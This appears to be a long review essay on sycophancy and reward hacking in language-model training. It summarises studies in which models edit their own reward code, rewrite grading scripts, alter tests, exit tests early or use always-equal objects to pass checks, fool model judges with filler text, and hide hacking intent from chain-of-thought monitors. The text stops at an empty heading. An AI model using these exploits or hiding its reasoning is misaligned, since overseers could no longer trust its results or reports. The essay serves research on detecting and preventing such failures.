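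Released models adjust their agreement to the person they are talking to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 of them, from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages written to invite undeserved agreement. Without background on the user, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate by 7 percentage points on average. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between profile and message.

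Models also agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% for users who seemed open to it. The preference data could have taught them this difference, because raters in the same study's datasets favored agreement more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement. A reward model could learn that pattern from averages over many raters, and the policy could then apply it without any aim of winning a good rating. Yang and colleagues' base models already leaned toward the user's stated opinions before anyone had rated their responses. Adapting to the user is therefore weaker evidence of exploitation in a released model than in Williams and Carroll's experiment, where the feedback during training rewarded the policy for singling people out.

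Sycophancy also doesn't clearly grow with ability in these models. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14, but by only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, a small model from 2024. Perez and colleagues reported the opposite pattern in 2022. The newer result doesn't isolate the effect of ability, though, because developers have since worked to reduce sycophancy. After the GPT-4o episode, for instance, OpenAI said it would change its training to steer models away from sycophancy. The profiles were also synthetic, and the models don't form a clean series of generations from each developer.

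### From flattery to tampering

If a model learned from sycophancy that it can game evaluators, it might game them in other tasks too. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a sequence of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. The first rewarded agreement with the user's politics, and in a later one the model could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then gave the model a task in which it could edit the code that computed its own reward, which it had never been trained to do.

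The model edited its reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of those it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. Retraining the model not to exploit the early tasks made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

The comparison suggests that the behavior did spread, but at a very low rate and under favorable conditions. "Sycophancy to Subterfuge" notes that the rewards were designed to steer the model toward known kinds of misbehavior and that the model could reason in a hidden scratchpad. Before the final test, training had also rewarded the model for altering a file to hide unfinished work, which is much closer to editing reward code than political flattery is. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that ordinary sycophancy alone leads a model to tamper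 with its reward.

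## How does reward hacking arise in coding and reasoning training?

In "Sycophancy to Subterfuge", the model very rarely edited its reward code, on a task it had never trained on. Such rare behavior matters much more when training rewards it. In coding and reasoning training, an attempt that passes the verifier without solving the task receives the same reward as a real solution, which makes similar attempts more likely.

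### How a rare shortcut becomes a habit

Much of this training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. The resulting number, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response:

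advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a hard programming problem. Seven fail, and one passes because it hard-codes the tests' expected outputs instead of computing them. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the shortcut has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has an advantage of −0.38. Training makes the shortcut much more likely and each failure slightly less likely. If one of the seven had solved the problem properly, it and the shortcut would each have an advantage of 1.73, because the verifier gives them the same reward.

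The shortcut then appears in more groups, which gives training more chances to reinforce it. Once all eight attempts pass, every advantage is zero and learning on that prompt stops, whether the policy solves the problem or uses the shortcut. The policy never needs information about why its response passed.

How common a shortcut becomes depends on how often honest attempts succeed. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. The formula multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, so the ratio of shortcuts to correct answers stays the same as before training. If 4% of responses to a problem are correct, 1% are shortcuts and the rest fail, a policy that produces only accepted responses will use the shortcut 20% of the time. On a harder problem where 1% of responses are still shortcuts but only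 0.01% are correct, it will use the shortcut 99% of the time.

Real training departs from this formula because all prompts share the same network weights. Rewarding a wrong answer on one prompt makes it more likely on other prompts, and rejecting it on another makes it less likely everywhere. Li and colleagues measured this effect by training a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of accepted errors constant.

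Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced that share to 2.5% when each wrong answer worked on only one problem, but the share ended at 16% on average when a single wrong answer worked on all 64 problems. That average depends heavily on one of the ten runs, which collapsed, and half of the runs ended below the starting level. At a learning rate three times higher, the shared wrong answer spread in all ten runs, and the share of wrong answers rose by 60 percentage points. When each problem had separate parameters, how many problems a wrong answer worked on made no difference.

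If large models behave the same way, training should favor general-purpose tricks such as interfering with the test program, which works on every problem that uses it, over wrong answers that each work on a single problem.

### Where the loopholes are

Some exploits in coding and reasoning training fit the response to the check, for example by hard-coding the outputs that visible tests expect or by inventing a derivation for a guessed answer. Others change the check itself. A policy with access to the files can rewrite a test, stop the test program before it records a failure, or replace the problem with an easier one. If the evaluator is another language model, the policy can also add text that makes a favorable verdict more likely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* orders such exploits by escalation, from those that target surface features to those that target the evaluation environment.

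*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. Programs that compare mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. When they accept an answer, it is right at least 99% of the time. Test suites more often err by accepting incorrect code. In one audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an automated attacker found fixes that were known to be incorrect but passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

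Training does not always exploit a loophole. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained a policy on MBPP, a set of short programming problems with weak tests. The weak tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out tests, and wrong programs that passed did not become more common over 800 steps. These programs look like the ordinary mistakes that Stroebl and colleagues found passing weak tests.

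### Hacks in companies' own training

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports clear exploits by an OpenAI reasoning model during training on coding tasks. According to the summary in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the model had access to both the code and the tests, and it learned to rewrite grading scripts and override the functions that checked its work. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught far more hacks than one that saw only its actions. When the researchers trained the model against the monitor, it kept hacking but hid its intent.

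The hacks were often visible in the model's reasoning, which is evidence that the policy represented the weakness as well as exploiting it. Trial and error could still have made the exploits common. A model that has already learned how test programs work can write a plan for bypassing one, and training will reinforce the plan if it succeeds.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude models in Anthropic's coding environments. The researchers told the models about exploits in advance, either in the prompt or through training on synthetic documents that mentioned them. Models that learned to hack also misbehaved in unrelated settings, for example by sabotaging safety-related code. This design can show that reinforcement turns knowledge of an exploit into a habit, but not how often a model would discover the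 exploit unaided. Ordinary training data can also supply this kind of knowledge, since they include documentation for test software.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach with four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on 1,461 difficult competition problems for 500 steps. The reward came from a leaky evaluator that ran the submitted code inside a standard testing program, so a submission could interfere with its own test. A strict evaluator called the submitted function from outside and compared its outputs as text, which blocked the three exploits under study. Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a hack only if it contained one of those exploits, passed the leaky evaluator and failed the strict one.

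When the prompt described the exploits, the pass rate on the leaky evaluator rose in all four models while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Telling the models not to use the exploits delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it. Hacking also emerged in all four when the models had learned about the exploits only from synthetic documents and the training prompt didn't mention them. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B mostly hacked by ending the test early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly altered how the testing program reported results.

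These conditions favored hacking because the problems were so hard that honest attempts rarely earned any reward. The experiment still shows that written reasoning can reveal little about hacking. Although nobody penalized the models for disclosing their hacks, the reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of them in the two Qwen models and nearly all in Llama and Gemma.

### How much knowledge does a policy need?

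Khalifa and colleagues varied the knowledge more directly. Their task is based on the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file that states the problem and the file that tests the solution. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, while the gold reward is 1 only if the arithmetic solves the original problem, which a program can check exactly.

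They first applied reinforcement learning to eight models without showing them any hacks. Six got better at the actual task, but Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The hack rate of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose to about 60%, and every hack changed the target to a number the model could reach. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce an exploit without a demonstration.

Khalifa and colleagues also trained the models on example solutions written by o4-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI, before reinforcement learning. They followed common practice and kept every example that passed the test. About 1.2% of the roughly 15,600 examples contained hacks, because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. After training on these examples, the models still almost never hacked. Reinforcement learning then raised the hack rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B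 to peaks of 80% to 90%, although neither had hacked without the examples.

Fewer than 200 bad examples were enough to lead to hacking, and they also determined which hack the model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always overrode the test, as in the examples, and hardly ever changed the target. With the hacks removed from the examples, hacking stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning, and the model's true success rate rose to about 78%, the highest of any condition. Even with the contaminated examples, Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked, and the smaller models' hacking rates stayed below 20%.

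Reward hacking also spread to other programming tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested three trained models on HumanEval, showing them up to three tests per problem and hiding the rest. A monitor model labeled a solution as a hack if it copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the hack rate rose from 0.04 before any of this training to 0.41 after it for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 0.03 to 0.38 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

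These figures are harder to interpret because they are shares of passing solutions. If a model solves fewer problems without hacking, the share of hacks rises even when it produces no more of them. The labels are also imperfect, since the monitor's agreement with human annotators ranged from moderate to substantial. But a tenfold rise is probably too large for either problem to explain fully. The models had learned to alter files on Countdown, but on HumanEval they hard-coded answers, so the behavior that carried over was broader than a single trick.

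Khalifa and colleagues conclude that "No hidden agenda is required" for reward hacking, only a loophole. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested almost the opposite of a model with a hidden agenda. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation. For this they used synthetic documents, example answers and reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded following the constitution. They then trained the model in coding environments that could be hacked.

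The tests in Impossible-LiveCodeBench contradict the task, so any solution that passes has cheated. On this benchmark, the original gpt-oss-20b's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38% during training. Models with the constitution also learned to hack, and mixing in more rewards for following it did not reduce the hacking. These models still hacked less than the original model on simple text tasks, which were unlike the coding environments, but monitors caught a smaller share of their coding hacks.

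This is evidence that a reward can override a trained principle that it contradicts. But the principle may not have generalized to coding. Before any of the hacking training, the models with the constitution hacked about as often as the original model on a related test based on SWE-bench. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the training overrode a firmly established principle.

### What happens when the loophole closes

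The clearest evidence that a policy exploits a particular flaw comes from a reasoning task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some of which travel east, and asked for a general rule that identifies the eastbound ones, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The verifier checked only whether the rule labeled the given trains correctly, so a response that listed the eastbound trains by name also passed.

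Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same base model with the same method, one using this verifier and the other using a verifier that renamed the trains and cars before checking the answer. A genuine rule still works after renaming, but a list of names doesn't. With the original verifier, a gap opened partway through training between the reward the model received and the reward it would have received under renaming, and the gap kept widening. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

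This change removed credit only for answers that depend on particular names and left valid rules alone, whereas a broader patch might have made the evaluator better in general. Exploitation of that flaw is therefore by far the best explanation of the result, although the evidence comes from a single pair of training runs on one type of logic puzzle.

### Responses that fool a model judge

Some of the most extreme failures occur when a language model judges whether an answer is correct. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a run in which Qwen2.5-7B trained on 30,000 questions with a 72-billion-parameter model as judge. The trained model stopped answering the questions and produced generic filler instead. According to Gupta and Joshi, about 94% of its responses were eventually the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as correct.

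In another study in their review, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly onto empty responses, which the policy settled on within about 170 steps. An empty response contains no persuasion and takes no skill to write. The policy only had to produce one by chance and be rewarded for it, so this is a clear case of exploitation that requires no understanding of the judge.

Fine-tuning the judge on such inputs cut its average number of wrong acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets, which suggests that these inputs had caused the collapses. But a new search found other inputs that fooled the fine-tuned judges 9% to 31% of the time, so fine-tuning had not removed the underlying weakness.

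Other exploits are more elaborate. While training an agent for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, researchers noticed it filling its answers with increasingly complex code until the judge model wrongly accepted them. Adding a check on answer style stopped this. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to predict how an environment will respond to an action, warns that policies can raise their scores by praising their own predictions. To prevent this, it bases part of the reward on a rule that a judge's biases can't affect. Both exploits look designed to fool a judge, though reinforcement would also produce a gradual increase in complexity if slightly more confusing answers passed slightly more often.

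A policy can collapse in a similar way without a separate judge. Some methods avoid the need for an answer key by rewarding whichever answer the policy gives most often. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward drives the policy toward its initially most likely answer, right or wrong. In one such run that Gupta and Joshi cover, the share of accurate rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

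Even a single training prompt can reinforce behavior that lowers accuracy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training a model on one example where bare answers earned high reward. The average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46 within 58 steps, and accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from 65% to 48%.

### Predicting the failure from the verifier

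If reinforcement is enough to explain these cases, we should be able to predict how training goes wrong from the verifier's errors, without assuming anything about the policy's goals. Several studies have tested this by building verifiers with known flaws.

Random errors do comparatively little damage. Suppose a verifier accepts a share *a* of incorrect responses and rejects a share *b* of correct ones, in both cases at random. A correct response then earns 1 − b on average and an incorrect one earns *a*, so being correct is worth:

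(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

If both error rates are 20%, a correct answer earns on average 0.6 more reward than a wrong one, instead of 1 more. The signal is weaker but still favors correct answers, and no feature of a wrong response makes it more likely to pass. In one experiment reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without errors. Random errors can do more harm with other models and training settings. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, collapsed at a 30% error rate.

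A verifier's systematic errors depend on something in the response, so a policy can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with a verifier that also accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened its responses with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic. Accuracy leveled off at 64%, by Gupta and Joshi's figures, compared with 86% for a verifier without errors. When the word was "python", the model wrote code it could not run and made up the output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

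Egashira and colleagues traced the difference to two quantities that researchers can measure before training: how often the starting policy uses the rewarded pattern, and whether responses with the pattern are more or less accurate than average. Common patterns led to collapse when they went with wrong answers and to a plateau when they went with correct ones. Rare patterns that went with wrong answers tended to disappear, because correct responses without them earned more reward. Training therefore doesn't always reinforce a rare shortcut, particularly when the policy can solve the task without it.

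The verifier's overall error rate poorly predicted training results. In another test, the verifier accepted answers close to the correct sum. It made fewer errors at the start when it accepted near misses on only one side of the sum than when it accepted them on both sides, but the results were worse, probably because one-sided errors pushed the policy toward consistently high or low answers.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for when hacks make up a growing share of accepted responses. Let q be that share. Let s_H, s_G and s_N be the directions in the network's parameter space that make hacks, correct responses and rejected responses more likely. In an idealized model of training with very small steps, q grows when:

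(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive if whatever makes correct responses more likely than rejected ones also favors hacks over correct responses. The second term is never negative, and for fixed directions it grows with q, so hacks can speed up their own spread. In a simple simulation, a policy became more accurate with training when hacks initially made up 10% of its accepted responses. When they made up 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The 30% case shows the same rise and fall seen in reward-model studies, although the simulated policy has no aims and the verifier never changes.

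Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was right in those digits and wrong elsewhere. The model was first fine-tuned on a mixture with equal numbers of correct responses and hacks, then trained with reinforcement learning. By the end, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. If reinforcement learning had merely filtered out rejected responses, about half of the accepted ones should have been correct. Instead, it shifted almost all of the probability to copying the hint, which is presumably easier to learn than the rules. Because the model had already seen many demonstrations of the hack, the experiment shows how hacks become more common during training, but not how a model discovers them.

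Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect such errors from the training record unless it contains some information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts. Without it, the record looks the same whether the accepted responses are right or wrong. When they checked a quarter of the accepted responses for correctness and used the results to adjust training, the model got 95.2% right.

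### Auditing the verifier before training

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which type of failure would occur. In their task, a model explains why a security policy allowed or blocked a request, citing the features of the request that mattered. A program can compute the real reasons for all 124,416 possible requests, so the gold reward is exact. This reward falls if an explanation leaves out real reasons or adds irrelevant ones.

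They built verifiers with different flaws and audited each on prepared explanations of known quality. The audit measured the *selection error*, which is the chance that a verifier ranks the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties as half, and whether the verifier scored explanations too high or too low on average. They then used a short pilot run to measure how often all of the policy's responses to a prompt received the same reward, in which case GRPO learns nothing from that prompt.

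The table gives the results of training a 4-billion-parameter model that started with a gold reward of 0.73. Two values mean two runs.

| What the verifier checked | Selection error | Proxy reward at the end | Gold reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, exactly | 0.00 | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.21 | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.67, 0.64 |
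| Whether the real reasons appear among those cited | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Only the decision, not the reasons | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| The reasons, misreading each feature 15% of the time | 0.14 | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| The reasons, confusing similar features | 0.03 | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.84, 0.81 |

A verifier that checks only whether the cited features are enough gives full marks to an explanation that cites every feature. The policy padded its explanations, citing eight features in one example where three had determined the decision. This counts as exploitation because the flaw is specific and padding gets a top score. The verifier that checked only the decision had the highest selection error, but the policy learned almost nothing from it because nearly every response received full reward and 137 of the 150 training steps had no effect.

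Random misreading lowered gold reward about as much as padding did, so gold reward alone wasn't enough to tell noise from exploitation here. Proxy reward did differ, as it was nearly perfect under padding and poor under noise. The number of cited features also rose under padding, but not consistently under noise.

After their first set of runs, Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a rule in which the damage was roughly proportional to the selection error multiplied by the share of training steps that had any effect. When this product was the same, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. In a second implementation, the same types of failure occurred and overscoring was again worse, but the amount of damage differed. Padding lowered gold reward by 0.22 in the first set of runs and by between 0.02 and 0.10 in the second implementation. Developers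 can therefore use this kind of audit to predict which failure to expect, but not how bad it will be.

The study also trained one policy using a verifier that included a language model as judge. The judge ranked explanations well but scored them slightly too low, and the policy improved about as much as it did with the exact verifier. This suggests that training with a model judge collapses only if the judge has an error that the policy can find and exploit.

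The errors a policy can reach depend on more than the verifier. Llama 3.1 8B almost never hacked in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, even after training on examples that contained hacks, but it hacked readily in Hu and colleagues' experiment. The experiments differ in which exploits were available, how the model learned about them and how often honest work was rewarded, so we can't tell which of these explains the different results.

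## Does exploitation depend on what the model can do and knows about its evaluator?

Interfering with a test program takes more skill than writing an empty response, so this kind of hacking should become more common as models become more capable. A policy that understands its evaluator might also find exploits sooner. Researchers first studied the link between ability and exploitation in agents that did not use language.

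### Abrupt changes in simulated agents

In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents on flawed proxy rewards in simulated environments. They varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the network, how finely the agent could control its actions, how noisy its observations were and how long it trained. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones.

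Sometimes the true reward fell sharply once ability passed a certain level. In a traffic simulation, the agent drove a car joining a highway. The proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars, while the true reward depended on average travel time. Small networks merged into the traffic. Larger ones stopped the car on the on-ramp, which let the many cars on the highway keep their speed but left one car stuck. A developer who had tested only small networks would have had no warning of this change. Pan and his colleagues called such shifts phase transitions.

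These experiments couldn't show whether the larger networks represented the flaw or just found a higher-scoring policy by trial and error. Language models can answer questions about their evaluators, so researchers can test for this knowledge directly.

### What a coding model learns about its tests

Beigi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on about 3,200 competition problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests that a program passed in an incomplete test suite with three planted weaknesses. A program could exploit these by returning an object that Python treats as equal to anything, exiting early, or adding a configuration file that changes how the tests run. The gold reward came from a complete test suite. The model saw only the problem statement, with no description of the tests or their weaknesses. A submission counted as a hack if its proxy reward was at least 0.8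 and its gold reward was below 0.1.

The researchers looked for three abilities in the policy: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and finding the gap in the tests that lets a wrong solution pass. They measured each ability in three ways. First, two judge models scored the reasoning that the policy wrote during training. Second, the judges scored the policy's answers to direct questions about a fixed set of solutions, whose test results the policy could not see.

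The third measure used the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, recorded just before it answered each question. For each ability, Beigi and colleagues averaged the activations that preceded high-scoring answers and subtracted the average for low-scoring ones, which gave a direction in the space of possible activations. They then measured how far the activations pointed in that direction at each checkpoint, or saved version of the model.

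The table gives the training step at which each ability emerged by the direct questions and by the activations.

| Ability | Question about a given solution | Onset in activations | Onset in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | Does it solve the task? | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting acceptance | Would a limited evaluator accept it? | 43 | 47 |
| Finding the gap | How could it pass despite failing the task? | 96 | 103 |

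Sustained hacking, which Beigi and colleagues define as a hack rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began near step 164. The proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86, while the gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. The hack rate approached 0.65. Gold reward rose and then fell, as it does in reward-model studies, but here the submissions show that exploits caused much of the fall.

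The model could therefore explain exploits before hacking became common, but not necessarily before its first hack. Beigi and colleagues follow one example across checkpoints. At step 40, the model submitted the always-equal object and described it as a correct solution. At step 80, it expressed uncertainty. At step 140, it wrote that the object didn't solve the problem but would still pass the tests. On a fixed set of hacks, the share that the model's reasoning treated as correct fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200, while the share it acknowledged as wrong rose from 11% to 74%. This pattern fits a model that finds a trick by trial and error and only later represents why it works.

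The early onset of correctness judgments is also weaker evidence of accurate judgment than it seems, because the judges scored how clearly the model assessed a solution, and a confident mistake could get a high score. This would explain why the ability appeared near step 27 even though the model still mistook most hacks for correct solutions at step 40.

The reasoning the policy wrote during training left out nearly a third of the exploit explanations it gave when asked directly, so Beigi and colleagues based their forecasts on its answers. Their combined score is the share of known hacks for which those answers clearly showed all three abilities.

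This combined score helped predict hacking that hadn't yet appeared. Among checkpoints with a hack rate below 5%, those with a low score averaged a 5% hack rate after another 20 steps, while those with a high score averaged 37%. But the comparison doesn't control for the amount of training, so the high-scoring checkpoints may just have been trained for longer.

### What happened when the tests changed

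Beigi and colleagues tested whether closing a flaw would stop the hacking or move it elsewhere. They copied the model at about step 180, when its hack rate was 40%, and continued training the copies under different rewards without telling the model about the change.

For each of three copies, the researchers patched two of the weaknesses and left one open. After 60 steps, 85% to 91% of each copy's hacks used the remaining weakness. The hack rate is more informative than this share, because a submission that relies on a patched weakness no longer passes and so no longer counts as a hack. Hacks using the open weakness made up 49% to 61% of submissions, more than all three kinds of hack combined before the patch. The policy had switched to the weakness that still worked instead of returning to honest solutions.

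The model's explanations of the open weakness improved 12 to 17 steps before the corresponding hacks increased. We would expect this if the model used its knowledge to choose a new exploit. But the same network updates could also change its explanations before they change its submissions, without one causing the other.

The researchers trained another copy on the gold reward. Its hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but its combined score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps, they restored the flawed tests, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. Training on the gold reward suppressed the exploits without removing the model's ability to explain them.

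Hacking could return quickly even if the policy had not been waiting for an opportunity, because a hack rate of 3% already gives reinforcement learning many hacks to reward. If training draws eight responses per prompt, about 22% of the groups will contain at least one hack, compared with 0.08% for a policy that hacks once in 10,000 attempts. The copy's greater knowledge may have helped, but its higher starting rate would have sped up the return anyway.

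### Does the policy use what it can explain?

A model that can explain an exploit when asked may not use that knowledge when it writes its submissions. Answering the direct questions is also easier than inventing an exploit, because the model is given a finished solution and only has to spot how it could pass while failing the task.

In several cases, a model's knowledge of exploits did not match how often it hacked. The copy trained on gold reward could still explain exploits but rarely used them. Beigi and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The tuned versions scored higher on the combined measure in all three families tested. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score, 0.82, but its hack rate of 0.48 was lower than those of the other tuned models. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training partly suppressed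 the hacking.

The best evidence that the policy uses this knowledge comes from intervening on its activations. Beigi and colleagues removed the directions for the three abilities from the activations. This lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. On coding problems without the flawed evaluator, accuracy fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. Removing a direction associated with coding success instead lowered accuracy to 0.44, so the fall in hacking wasn't just a general loss of coding ability.

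The measurements also worked on types of exploit that the researchers had held out, and on solutions that weren't hacks. This makes it less likely that these directions captured the look of exploit code instead of knowledge about the tests.

Removing the directions did not turn hacks into correct programs, though. Ordinary failures became more common, and the policy also failed more often on tasks where it had previously passed the incomplete tests with partly correct programs. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the directions help the policy write programs that pass these particular tests, by honest or dishonest means. These results are good evidence that the policy represents and uses information about its evaluator, but they don't establish that all of the hacking depends on it.

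Because the weaknesses were planted, the experiment supports only limited conclusions about models in general. Planting them made it possible to identify hacks reliably and to patch one weakness at a time, but it also guaranteed that useful exploits existed. The results show what a policy can learn when its tests contain known loopholes, but not how often it would find unknown ones in a better test suite.

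### A threshold between small and large models?

Beigi and colleagues repeated the training with smaller Qwen2.5 models. The table gives the combined score and hack rate at the end of training.

| Parameters | Combined score | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 14 billion | 0.78 | 0.65 |

They describe the pattern as threshold-like. The set-up also lists a 32-billion-parameter model, but the discussion of the size comparison gives no result for it, so it is unclear whether hacking keeps rising, levels off or falls in models with more than 14 billion parameters.

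The difference in score between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models may also owe less to size than it seems. The 7-billion-parameter model's combined score matches the one the paper reports elsewhere for the base model, before instruction tuning. The 14-billion-parameter figures match the main run, which used an instruction-tuned model. The instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.74. If the size comparison mixes base and instruction-tuned models, instruction tuning accounts for most of the difference in score.

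The difference in hacking between models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters is much larger. But with no sizes in between, we can't tell whether there is a threshold or a steep but gradual rise. The data also don't show that larger models hack more because they understand the tests better.

### Finding an exploit by chance

A larger model may simply produce a working exploit more often. It writes fewer programs with syntax errors and has learned more about testing software, so more of its random variations will happen to pass. Reinforcement can then make those exploits more frequent.

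Training can make a gradual difference in ability look like a threshold. If a training run multiplies the odds of hacking by 20,000 whatever the model's size, the final hack rate depends on how often the model hacked at the start.

| Hack rate before training | Hack rate after training |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% |

If each step up in model size made exploits ten times as common at the start of training, the smallest model would seem almost never to hack and the largest would hack nearly all the time, even though no new kind of behavior had appeared in between. Longer training should then make the smaller models hack too. If they instead lack some necessary ability, longer training shouldn't make them hack until they acquire it.

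*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the best test of this explanation so far. It covers 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems. In the main environment, the prompt mentioned but didn't show the function that would test the solution, so the model could write its own, more lenient version. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses were hacks.

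With the same starting model, hacking began earlier when the policy produced more responses per prompt, as we would expect if chance discovery matters. With 16 prompts per step, going from 16 to 64 responses per prompt raises the total from 256 to 1,024 responses per step. If one response in 10,000 is a hack, the expected wait for the first one falls from about 40 steps to 10.

But the initial hack rate didn't determine the onset by itself. Some policies that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach the halfway point. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) also treats hacking as a matter of both training dynamics and badly specified rewards. Deng and colleagues cite it as evidence that the initial rate is informative, but found that the rest of the training recipe matters too.

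The order of the training problems, for instance, had a large effect on when hacking began. Starting with easy problems made it begin earlier than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems are left for later, when there are few correct responses to compete with the hacks. Orders they chose with the help of a simulator delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders. The same model can therefore seem much more or less prone to hacking depending on how developers arrange its training data.

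The simulator has no variable for what the policy knows about its evaluator. For each prompt, it tracks only the probabilities of a correct response, a hack or anything else. At each simulated step, it draws responses, compares their rewards and adjusts the probabilities, including those for other prompts.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict when the larger model would begin hacking under eight training recipes. The only information they gave it about the larger model was how that model behaved before training. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, while estimates from five real runs of each recipe were off by 23.5%. The simulator's error was zero for one recipe, probably because hacking never became dominant, in which case the study counts the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the simulator's average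 error is 12.9%.

Between these two sizes, starting frequencies and the smaller model's learning dynamics are enough to predict the onset of hacking fairly well. The larger model doesn't seem to need a different way of finding exploits. Knowledge could still matter, since knowing how test functions work could be why a model hacks more often at the start. Writing a lenient test function is also fairly easy, and the simulator might do worse with an exploit that the smaller model couldn't write at all.

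Sampling frequency also can't explain which failures spread. In a second environment, a program could earn full reward by passing only the examples in the prompt. Among responses that passed the examples but failed the full tests, honest mistakes were fairly common at first and obvious hard-coding was much rarer, but training made hard-coding dominant. Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment suggests this happened because hard-coding is a shortcut that works on many problems.

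### When size makes little difference

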